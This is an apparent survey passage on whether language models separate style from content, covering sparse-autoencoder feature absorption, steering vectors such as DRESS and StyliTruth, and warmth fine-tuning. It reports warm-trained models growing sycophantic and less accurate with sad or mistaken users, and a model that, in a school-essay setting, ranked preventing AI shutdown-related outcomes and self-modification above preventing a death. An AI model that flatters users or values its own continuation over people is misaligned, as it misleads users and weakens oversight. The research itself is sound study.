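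In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this argument with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have features for "blue" and "square", and a large one a feature for "blue square". They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features from a smaller one, as a combined feature would. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large dictionary, to break its features into parts. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among other things. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what the large dictionary contained did not break down this way.

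Large dictionaries also split general features into narrower ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". Finding separate features for casual greetings, casual insults and casual praise would therefore not show that the model lacks a general feature for casual register.

A subtler problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays in the dictionary but is inactive in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents spelling. One SAE feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on *short*, where a separate feature for that word was active instead. Part of the *short* feature's direction pointed towards "starts with S". Switching the feature off affected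 the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once Chanin and colleagues removed that part, which suggests that the *short* feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one.

The cause is again the penalty on active features. Whenever *short* occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so the dictionary can use one fewer active feature by building the letter into its feature for the word. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's feature for the first absorbed the second.

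*Kid* is almost always casual, just as *short* always starts with S. A general casual feature could therefore stop firing on *kid* while the *kid* feature came to include the casual direction. The register would then appear in the dictionary as part of the word. Absorption could also explain why feature 93521 fired almost exclusively on slang but missed three quarters of it. It might be a general slang feature that doesn't fire where more specific features represent the slang instead, or it might just be a narrow feature, and the counts alone don't show which.

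A strong penalty can also produce the opposite error. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for cases where a dictionary has one feature for a whole family, such as fruit, in place of features for apples, bananas and pears. If $k$ members of the family are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by $\alpha$, describing them all with one feature saves $\lambda(k-1)$ in penalty and adds $\alpha^2 k$ in error. The single feature is cheaper once

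$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If *kid* and *child* are two candidates for the next word, each at a distance of 0.3 from the shared meaning "young human", then with $k = 2$ the threshold is 0.18. Above that threshold, the dictionary would have one feature for both words, and the difference in register would disappear from the description. Meaning would then appear free of register, as the surface-filter view predicts, even in a model that represents the two words separately.

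So the dictionary size and penalty strength that researchers choose can both affect which view seems right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, the public collection that both the slang study and the emotion study used for Gemma. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The Gemma dictionaries they tested had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the one in the slang study has 131,072. Kialy and colleagues used only that width, so their results can't show whether a smaller dictionary would have had more shared features and fewer specific to one language.

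Splitting and absorption both hide general features, so a dictionary of this size could produce many of the 210 features on only one language's list at layer 20 even if the model had a common direction for slang. Those features are therefore weak evidence that the model represents slang separately in each language. The ten features on all three lists appeared despite splitting and absorption. The main doubt about those ten is whether they represent casualness or the praise and topics that go with it.

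## Is there one style direction, and can it be added on its own?

Steering with a vector made from average activations avoids the problems of SAE dictionaries because it doesn't need one. If adding the vector makes the output more formal but changes little else, the researcher seems to have found a separate register component and increased it, as the surface-filter view would predict.

However, a model in which register and content interact strongly could give exactly the same vector. Suppose the formal and informal texts cover the same contents equally often. In the interaction model, the content parts and the interaction parts both average to zero over the contents, which leaves

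$$v = \bar h_{\text{formal}} - \bar h_{\text{informal}} = b_{\text{formal}} - b_{\text{informal}}$$

The interaction has dropped out, however large it was. Adding $v$ may move most texts in roughly the right direction even if each set of near-synonyms needs a slightly different vector, so success on average doesn't show which of the two models is right. In practice, $v$ also includes any difference in topic between the two sets of texts.

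### What a style vector contains

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, ran one of the first such tests on a model larger than GPT-2. They steered Alpaca-7B, an early open alternative to ChatGPT, with vectors made by contrasting texts in one style with texts in the other styles. The styles were positive and negative sentiment in Yelp restaurant reviews, six emotions in Reddit comments, and Shakespeare's English and modern translations of it. A probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones almost perfectly at layers 18 to 20, so they added the vectors there.

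Steering clearly changed the answers to open questions but hardly affected the answers to 50 factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. This is consistent with tone being a filter that doesn't change facts, but there is also little room for tone in a one-line answer.

Steering also changed the content of longer answers. With the vector for positive reviews, Alpaca described a typical family's day in 1980 mainly in terms of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The focus on food comes from the restaurant reviews used to make the vector. Asked for an anecdote about a holiday, Alpaca wrote about a happy beach trip when steered toward positive sentiment, and about racist abuse and an assault when steered toward negative sentiment. Some of that change is expected, because a negative anecdote needs bad events. The Shakespeare texts were better matched, since each line had a modern translation. Even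 so, the Shakespearean definition of happiness included a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord", while the modern one did not mention religion.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue that vectors made by averaging generally mix several concepts, some of meaning and some of style. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between individual pairs of texts, before averaging, and obtained component vectors with distinguishable effects on the output.

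Konen and colleagues relied on automatic classifiers and selected examples. Some of the same researchers later tested the method on human readers, in the study by Diallo and colleagues. Each of the 190 raters read answers to one of 19 prompts, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, and rated how strongly every text conveyed each emotion on a scale from 0 to 7. These are the average ratings for the intended emotion, with the number of Reddit comments behind each vector:

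| Emotion | No steering | Strongest steering | Comments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 881 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 814 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 19,440 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 3,622 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 5,682 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 5,839 |

The vector for fear worked well with a seventh as many comments as the one for surprise, so a lack of data can't explain why surprise failed. Raters also often disagreed about which texts sounded surprised, so surprise may be hard to convey in writing.

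Steering towards one emotion also added others. Raters found that texts steered towards anger expressed more disgust and sadness as well as more anger. The automatic classifier mostly missed these other emotions, so steering studies that use only a classifier should be read with caution. The other emotions may come from the vector, or angry writing may usually sound disgusted too. The raters judged emotion and comprehensibility, but were not asked whether the steered texts still made the same claims.

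### Separate aspects of style share a direction

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, split an author's style into aspects such as tone, vocabulary and structure, and looked for a direction for each. They had a language model rewrite a sample of the author's writing so that one aspect became its opposite, for example literal in place of figurative, and everything else stayed the same. The direction for aspect $d$ is the activation on the author's text minus the average activation on the rewrites:

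$$s_d = h_{\text{author}} - \bar h_{\text{rewrite},d}$$

The original and the rewrites are about the same thing, so the topic should largely cancel.

To check the rewrites, Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how much each of six aspects had changed. They also steered Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with one direction at a time while it rewrote other texts in the author's style. The last column gives the resulting similarity to the author, according to a model trained to compare styles:

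| Aspect | Rewrites in which it changed most | Similarity to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% | 0.310 |
| Tone | 93.5% | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.463 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.399 |

A rewriter can replace words and leave the rest of a text alone, but can hardly reorganise an argument without changing the sentences too. The result for structure is not far above the 17% expected from choosing among the six aspects at random. The rewrites for vocabulary, the aspect closest to the choice between *kid* and *child*, isolated their aspect best, but the vocabulary direction had the weakest effect. The direction for figurative language had the strongest effect, although half of its rewrites changed another aspect more. A direction may imitate an author well because it mixes several aspects.

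The directions for different aspects were similar, with positive cosines for every pair. Tran and colleagues removed the main component they shared and examined what was left of each, the residual. On average, a residual was 63% as long as the original vector. The shared component must have been about 78% as long, since the two are perpendicular and $0.63^2 + 0.78^2 \approx 1$. Of the pairs of residuals, 60% pointed in opposing directions (negative cosine).

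Tran and colleagues describe this as conflict between aspects, but much of it follows from the arithmetic. When all the vectors point broadly the same way, the common component lies close to their average, so the residuals $r_d$ add up to roughly zero. Squaring that sum gives

$$\sum_{d \neq e} r_d \cdot r_e \approx -\sum_d \lVert r_d\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is negative, so the residuals must oppose each other on average. If the six aspects were unrelated apart from the common component, every pair of residuals would have a cosine of about −0.2. The 40% of pairs that don't oppose each other are more informative, because they show that some aspects are related. Vocabulary and syntax formed one group, and perspective and structure formed an opposing group.

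The residuals affect style, but most of the effect came from the common component. Steering with the common component alone gave a similarity of 0.267. Adding the combined residuals raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. The residuals by themselves gave a negative score.

The common component may have little to do with the author. The same text by the author apparently serves as the starting point for every aspect, and two differences that start from the same point will resemble each other. If the author's text and the rewrites all varied independently and by the same amount, the cosine between two such differences would already be 0.5. The rewrites also resemble each other because a language model wrote them all, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the common component may partly reflect that model. It could represent "less like a language model" as much as "like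 this author". Comparing the component across authors would help to distinguish the two, since a direction that was nearly the same for everyone could hardly represent one person's style.

The full method, which combines four aspects, produces a style that people recognise. People preferred its imitations to those of TinyStyler, a small system trained for the task, in 114 of 185 judgements that weren't ties. But its advantage shrank when the task was only to change formality. An author's style may need several directions even if formality needs only one.

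### Two unrelated vectors, similar results

Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, made steering vectors for the same authors in two ways. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write the abstract of an AI paper from an outline, in the style of the paper's first author. To make an *extracted* vector, they averaged the model's activations on three of the author's other abstracts and subtracted the average on neutral abstracts that Qwen had written for the same papers. To make a *learned* vector, they trained a second network to take those three real abstracts as input and produce a vector that would steer Qwen to reproduce the author's own abstract for the outlined paper.

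They measured style with a classifier that matches an abstract to one of the authors. These are the percentages it matched correctly, for 203 authors used in training and 328 new ones:

| Abstracts | Familiar authors | New authors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no steering | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, extracted vectors | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, learned vectors | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Written by the authors | 53.2% | 41.5% |

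The classifier matched 31.0% of the unsteered abstracts to the right author, compared with 0.5% for guessing, even though those abstracts contain no deliberate imitation. Researchers tend to return to the same topics, and the classifier had learned those topics. When a fine-tuned model wrote up somebody else's paper in the target author's style, the classifier picked the target author only 0.3% of the time.

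The gains from steering are small by comparison. For familiar authors, the extracted vectors led to seven more correct matches among 203 abstracts and the learned vectors led to eight more, but these gains could be due to chance. The corresponding gains of 11 and 18 among the 328 new authors make a real effect more likely.

The extracted and learned vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. At layers 18, 19 and 20, their average cosine was between −0.03 and −0.05, close to that of two random vectors in a space with 2,560 dimensions. The extracted vectors were also concentrated in a few dimensions, whereas the learned ones were spread over many. The learned vectors acted on all 36 layers, so the three layers compared may not account for their whole effect, but learned steering restricted to those three layers still reached 34.0%. Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated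 directions work about equally well, and that changing the style doesn't require finding one particular direction.

They acknowledge that this argument has a gap, because they didn't test whether a vector made for one author works better for that author than a vector made for another. The extracted vectors are differences between human and machine writing, much like those of Tran and colleagues, and the learned vectors come from training on human abstracts. Both may just have made Qwen sound more human, which would bring its abstracts closer to those of any author in the data. A control would be to generate the same abstract with the right author's vector and with another author's. If both scored 35%, the experiment would be weak evidence about individual style.

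The choice of layers can also matter a lot. In the experiment's preliminary tests, the extracted vectors scored 36.0% when added at layers 18 to 20, the layers Konen and colleagues had used, but only 2.5% when added at all 36. This difference doesn't show that the model handles style at layers 18 to 20, because the learned vectors did about as well at all 36 layers as at three, and Diallo and colleagues steered every layer of their model successfully.

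The difference may come from the total strength of the steering. Whatever one layer adds stays in the residual stream, so the additions accumulate. Popp and colleagues used full strength at all 36 layers. The strongest setting in the human evaluation was 0.35 at each of 32 layers, equivalent to about 11 layers at full strength, and stronger settings often made the text incoherent. The comparison is rough because the vectors and models differ. Still, the collapse to 2.5% is what one would expect from steering too strongly, so it is weak evidence about where a model handles style.

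### Removing content before learning style

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, remove content from the activations before a model learns an author's style. First, a language model restates each passage as plain factual statements. Wang and colleagues then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for an otherwise unchanged model, to predict those statements. In each of the attention components they modify, they find up to 16 input directions that the adapter relies on most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, they delete them from the activation $x$:

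$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

Finally, they train a new adapter on the original passages, with the content directions missing.

They used the method, called EDITORS, both to identify authors and to imitate them. For identification with Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended heavily on how they started the final adapter:

| Training | 50 news writers | 50 bloggers | 30 novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3% | 65.3% | 75.7% |
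| EDITORS, starting from nothing | 66.8% | 62.1% | 73.3% |
| EDITORS, starting from an adapter briefly trained on the full texts | 80.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

The version in the last row beat every other method tested. But removing the content directions was not enough by itself, since the version that started from nothing did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Content also helps identify an author, and an adapter trained on the full texts can learn their favourite topics as well as their style.

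For imitation, Wang and colleagues preferred to start from scratch, because starting from the briefly trained adapter gave about the same style score but made the model copy more from the novels and follow the requested content less closely. Given a short description of what to write, the version that started from scratch imitated the 30 novelists better than an ordinary fine-tuned system (a style score of 55 against 44), followed the description more closely and copied less from the novels. Four of the six classifiers behind the style score were trained with EDITORS. Two independent style models also ranked this version first, though they matched only about a fifth of its texts to the right author. Raising the number of deleted directions from 4 to 16 improved the content score from 55 to 70, with little effect on style.

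Wang and colleagues' results fit a partial overlap between style and content directions, which they assumed when they designed the method. Deleting 16 content directions should have damaged the imitation if style used the same ones. But the timing of the deletion wouldn't matter if the two were completely separate, and it did. When Wang and colleagues trained an adapter normally and deleted the directions afterwards, it was far worse than EDITORS at identifying authors, so an adapter trained in the usual way relies on those directions for information about the author too.

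Deleting these directions can't show how large the overlap is, because they may not represent content alone. From the plain factual statements, a classifier could still pick the right writer out of 50 news writers 53% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. Some of that accuracy comes from topic, but some may come from style that survived the restatement. Deleting only 16 of 4,096 directions also leaves plenty of content in place.

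### What a working vector can establish

Successful steering shows that adding a vector at certain layers and at a certain strength is enough to change the style of the output. Comparisons with random vectors, like the one in the slang study, make this more convincing.

Sufficiency doesn't make the vector unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason. For a small push $v$, the change in the model's word scores is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the later layers respond. If there is a vector $v_0$ that they ignore, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

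$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers just as well as $v$. The invented model with two coordinates, one for "young human" and one for formality, makes this concrete. Give it a third coordinate that has no effect on any word. The pushes $(0, -1, 5)$ and $(0, -1, -5)$ then make *kid* more likely by exactly the same amount, although their cosine is −0.92.

To test this on real models, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed two formality vectors in each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first was the usual difference between average activations on formal and informal text, and the second was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between them was only 0.14 in Qwen and 0.20 in Llama, yet a classifier rated the texts produced with each vector about equally formal. Two vectors with little effect would also produce similar ratings, so the comparison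 is informative only if both clearly changed the formality of the text.

The later layers seem to distinguish between vectors that are equivalent for a formality classifier. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its scores for the next word by a distance of 44, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 41. If the later layers had ignored the second vector, that distance would have been close to zero. It is still hard to infer the model's own register direction from how formal its output sounds, because many directions would produce output that sounds just as formal.

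A steering vector can also change a model's output without resembling anything the model does on its own. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on two word tasks. They gave a Llama model English words with Spanish translations, but shuffled the pairs so that they no longer demonstrated translation. A vector added at a chosen layer restored most of the lost ability. It had 82% of the effect of copying in the states from an unshuffled prompt at that layer and every later one. But the vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states at the chosen layer. In a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference. The vectors had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size, and copying in the natural state at the chosen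 layer alone had almost no effect either.

Shih and colleagues chose tasks and settings in which steering worked well, and neither task was about style. Style vectors can also be much less extreme. Popp and colleagues extracted vectors that are natural differences and added them at 0.875 of their size in each of three layers, for a total of about 2.6 times the natural difference. The objection is therefore weaker for style, but so far these smaller vectors have had only a small effect on style.

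The same study includes an example of better evidence. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a puzzle through a series of moves and write down each state. They then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. In 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, the model applied the next move to the changed state. When they swapped the move, the result changed accordingly. A push towards one fixed answer could not explain this, so the model was using the changed state in its next step.

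An equivalent test for register would change the model's internal representation of how casual the message is, then check that the effect depends on what the model writes next. *Fire* should become more likely as praise for a song, but not in a report about a burning warehouse. None of the style experiments above included such a test. They show that adding a vector can be enough to make a model's writing more casual, angrier or more Shakespearean, but not that the model uses the same vector when a chatty message leads it to write *kid*.

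## Does changing the tone change what is said?

On the surface-filter view, a model adds tone after choosing the content, so changing the tone should not change the facts, judgements or advice in its answers. Researchers test this by steering a model towards a style, training it on that style or asking for it, and then checking the content of its answers. The content usually changes too. This counts against the surface-filter view only if the change in style caused the change in content, and most of the experiments changed something else at the same time.

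### Steering towards Shakespeare

*Dressing Up LLM* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents DRESS, a steering method meant to change the style of a model's answers without changing their meaning. The researchers steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open model, towards Shakespeare's English and towards the Chinese of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century novel. To get pairs of texts that differed only in style, they had GPT-4 rewrite lines from the plays and the novel in modern language, and ordinary chatbot answers in the old styles.

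Each layer's attention consists of many *heads*, which bring in different information from earlier positions. Ma and colleagues trained a probe on every head to tell the stylised answers from the ordinary ones, and kept the heads whose probes did best on new pairs. Every layer had some style-sensitive heads, and no layer stood out. But the probes read the last token of a finished answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model determines style before or after content.

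Within each chosen head, they subtracted the ordinary activation from the stylised one for every pair, and found the few directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ that account for most of these differences. Together the directions form a *style subspace*. DRESS steers by changing the head's activation $u$ only within that subspace:

$$u' = u + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \lambda\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i$$

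Here $\beta_i$ is the average difference between the two styles along $v_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The number $\gamma_i$, between −1 and 1, strengthens the push at tokens where the activation has not yet reached the style's average, and weakens it where the activation has passed that average.

Ma and colleagues measured how much meaning survived by comparing sentence embeddings of the steered and unsteered answers. The style score is the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target style. ITI, an older method, also steers selected heads but adds only one direction to each.

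| Method | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: meaning | Chinese novel: style | Chinese novel: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRESS | 99.5% | 73.3% | 97.0% | 70.8% |
| ITI | 99.5% | 70.5% | 84.7% | 70.3% |
| Prompt with three examples | 98.0% | 69.9% | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 69.8% | 85.3% | 69.0% |

When Ma and colleagues raised $\lambda$, both steering methods eventually lost meaning and fluency, but DRESS kept more of both than ITI did. Embeddings also reflect style, so a score of 73% doesn't mean that 27% of the content disappeared. The paper doesn't report what a perfectly faithful rewrite would score, so readers can use the table to rank the methods but not to measure how much meaning any of them lost.

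DRESS looks worse when tested on facts. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, steered the same Qwen model towards the same two styles and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans, the model steered with DRESS answered that some might learn arithmetic if they "dwell in colleges or academies". An error like this is easy to miss when comparing embeddings, because the answer is still about birds and arithmetic.

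Shen and colleagues, who developed StyliTruth, had a language model judge whether each answer was both true and informative, ignoring its style. LM-Steer, developed by Han and colleagues, acts on a model's output.

| Method | Chinese novel: style | Chinese novel: true and informative | Shakespeare: style | Shakespeare: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 7.5% | 59.7% | 38.8% | 23.6% |
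| ITI | 97.5% | 9.7% | 98.8% | 19.4% |
| DRESS | 98.8% | 30.6% | 97.5% | 33.3% |
| StyliTruth | 91.3% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 38.9% |

The comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline, the model with no steering. The nearest substitute is LM-Steer on the Chinese questions, where it barely changed the style and 60% of its answers were true and informative. DRESS scored 29 points lower than that, and StyliTruth 10 points lower. The English results have no similar substitute, because LM-Steer produced less of the style and fewer true and informative answers than DRESS.

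The test was also small, apparently only 72 questions, since all the truthfulness scores are multiples of 1/72. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in Shakespearean English was four questions. Even with StyliTruth, only 43% of the Shakespearean answers were informative, which suggests that strong steering made the answers worse in general, not just less truthful.

### How StyliTruth separates style from truth

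Shen and colleagues trace the errors to attention heads that respond to both style and truth. For each head, they computed a style direction (the average difference between stylised and ordinary answers) and a truth direction (the average difference between true and false answers), then calculated the cosine between the two.

In heads whose probes did well on both tasks, the cosine between the style and truth directions was about 0.7 standard deviations further from zero than in the other heads. Pushing one of these heads towards the style therefore also moves it along the truth direction.

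They also found that the style direction of one head was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction of another. This is much weaker evidence of separation than it sounds, because each head has its own coordinates and its own matrix that maps its output into the residual stream. Directions that look perpendicular in the heads' coordinates can therefore have overlapping effects on the stream.

In the attention heads that respond to both style and truth, StyliTruth first finds a style subspace, as DRESS does. It then removes the style directions from every difference between a true and a false answer, with the same operation Wang and colleagues used to remove content.

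The main directions in what remains form a truth subspace perpendicular to the style subspace. StyliTruth then pushes the model towards the style in one subspace and towards truth in the other.

An example with invented numbers shows what this achieves. Suppose the style direction in some head is $(1, 0)$ and the truth direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. A push of length 1 along the style direction then moves the activation 0.6 backwards along the truth direction. Removing the style part of the truth direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$. A push of length 0.75 in that direction moves the activation 0.6 forwards along the original truth direction without changing the style. This second push offsets the loss but doesn't prevent the style push from causing it.

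So StyliTruth compensates for the overlap between style and truth but doesn't remove it. With the style push switched off, the strength of the truth push made little difference, which suggests that the gain didn't come from a general increase in Qwen's truthfulness across styles. Without the step that separates style from truth, only 31.9% of the Chinese answers were true and informative, compared with 50.0% for the full method. But removing the token-by-token adjustment of strength lowered the score at least as much, so part of the loss comes from pushing too hard in the wrong places.

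StyliTruth does not restore all the facts either. One of the sample answers that Shen and colleagues present as accurate says, in Shakespearean English, that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat, when in fact they knew it was round.

### Training a model to be warm

Training can change a model's style without a steering vector, so a badly made vector can't be the cause of the side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the final version of their study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their exact meaning. They trained five models on the rewrites and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

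On plainly worded questions, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, below the headline range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less when the right answer was unwelcome.

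Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral, to check whether any fine-tuning would cause the same increase in errors. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the increase, although the warm and cold rewrites may differ in other ways too.

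Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the study needed a control with no change of tone at all. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on three versions of it. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one fitted the tone to the subject. Averaging their results for TruthfulQA, trivia and medical questions over the three models gives these losses of accuracy:

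| Training replies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 points |
| Warm | 5.9 points |
| Tone fitted to the subject | 5.8 points |

In these models, then, warmth added nothing to the damage. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between chatty training conversations and single factual questions.

The two controls gave different results, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. The cold models were much larger and were trained on a tenth as many conversations, with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten. Shi and colleagues trained their control on old, unedited ChatGPT replies. They also tested misconceptions by having the model choose between two answers, but a model can choose the right answer in such a test and still fail to give it to a sad user who believes the opposite.

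Another of their experiments does show an effect of tone. They had GPT-4o answer 4,803 prompts, either always warmly or in a tone suited to the task, such as a firm tone for prompts that invite agreement. All three models scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure when trained on the warm answers than when trained on the others (0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, for example). But GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers from scratch, so they may have differed in substance as well as tone.

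Making a reply warmer also changes what it says. The warm rewrites contained validating language, and telling users that they are right about something is a claim. Requests for friendliness also added content in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), where friendly replies gained expressions of concern, advice to take care and offers of further help. Judges often found the friendly replies less professional. Of the replies judged less professional, 67% had gained an exclamation mark, compared with 29% of the rest.

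### Old names for birds

A cleaner experiment would train a model on words that differ in tone but not in what they refer to. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues that came close to this. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk" for the swallow-tailed kite. The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that it would even state that the United States had 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889.

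The old names are nearly synonymous with the modern ones, and the training included nothing about politics or geography. If a word's old-fashioned tone were only added after the model had settled on an answer, learning to use such words would not change the number of states the model gives.

Marks and colleagues explain the result by proposing that training on an answer makes the model's assistant more like a character who would give it, and someone who uses Audubon's names probably lives in the nineteenth century. This explanation only requires the model to have learned that the old-fashioned tone and the old facts go together, not that they share a representation.

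The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke and colleagues strengthened it. They first trained two small open models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael received one of the old names, and at most 10% of later answers to Michael sounded nineteenth-century. When they added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice received current names, that share rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, while the share for other users stayed low. So small models can also connect vocabulary with an era, at least when the training data contrasts old names with current ones.

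The effects of training on content also spread to other topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics, and its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction. The spread from bird names to geography is therefore not evidence of a special link between style and meaning.

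### When the task sets the register

In ordinary use, a model's register usually changes because the task does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a vlog script, or with no task. The questions about countries included which has better vibes and which is more democratic. Changing the task significantly shifted Llama-3.3-70B's ranking of countries in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30.

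The models also chose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a score to each outcome and treated the ratio of two scores as an exchange rate. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When the setting was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when the setting was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no setting.

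Stated preferences and register thus change together, but register is probably not what moves the preferences. News articles and school essays are formal, Reddit posts and vlog scripts informal. If register were responsible, two tasks in the same register should produce similar rankings, and they don't. These are the average changes in rank among the 50 outcomes:

| Tasks compared | Register | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
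|---|---|---|---|
| News, school | both formal | 2.0 | 15% |
| Reddit, vlog | both informal | 2.9 | 24% |
| News, Reddit | different | 2.9 | 24% |
| School, Reddit | different | 2.8 | 23% |
| News, vlog | different | 2.0 | 15% |
| School, vlog | different | 1.9 | 12% |

Pairs in the same register differ by 2.45 places on average and pairs in different registers by 2.4. Reddit stands out, but its users hold unusual opinions as well as writing casually. As Trhlik and colleagues note, a task fixes the audience and the point of view as well as the register, so their study can't isolate any one of the three.

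### Correlation or a shared representation?

Someone who thinks register has its own direction can explain most of this evidence. Some of the side effects come from crude vectors. A vector made from Shakespeare's plays encodes subjects like kings and ghosts as well as words like *thou* and *verily*, and steering strongly with it can make answers incoherent. Other side effects come from correlations in the training text. Casual text is probably less accurate on average, people comforting a friend seldom correct them, and writers who used Audubon's bird names lived when the United States was smaller.

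A model trained to predict text will learn such correlations however it represents register. Suppose that 90% of formal texts get some fact right, but only 70% of casual ones do. A perfect predictor would then have

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{formal}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{casual}) = 0.7$$

A network can produce these probabilities whether it uses one direction for register and another for the fact or mixes the two. We therefore can't tell which kind of network we have from a loss of accuracy after a change of register.

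This reply defends the surface-filter view's claim that register is separate from content, but not its claim that register is added afterwards. If casualness makes a wrong fact more likely, the model must take register into account before it has settled the fact, since a filter acting on finished content could not have that effect. Register could still have its own direction, but it would have to act early enough to influence the content. Steering experiments are weaker evidence about order, because the researcher chooses the layers at which to add the vector.

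The idea that steering vectors are crude fits the steering results well. DRESS, which filters out directions that have little to do with style, kept more facts than ITI, and StyliTruth recovered more again in the Chinese test. Crude vectors can't explain the results from warmth training or bird names, because nobody added a vector in either case. Correlation explains both, including the larger loss of accuracy with sad users, and can also explain why Reddit posts come with different preferences.

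There is some direct evidence that a model can keep a warm tone without the errors that tend to accompany it. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt with instructions to match warmth to the situation and stay firm when a user pushes back. The prompt cut GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy, or undue agreement, from 27.4% to 8.2%, and the model still acknowledged what users had disclosed. In three other recent models, the rate fell by roughly half or more. Because the prompt has separate instructions for tone and firmness, the results show that these models can combine the two, but not that they represent them separately.

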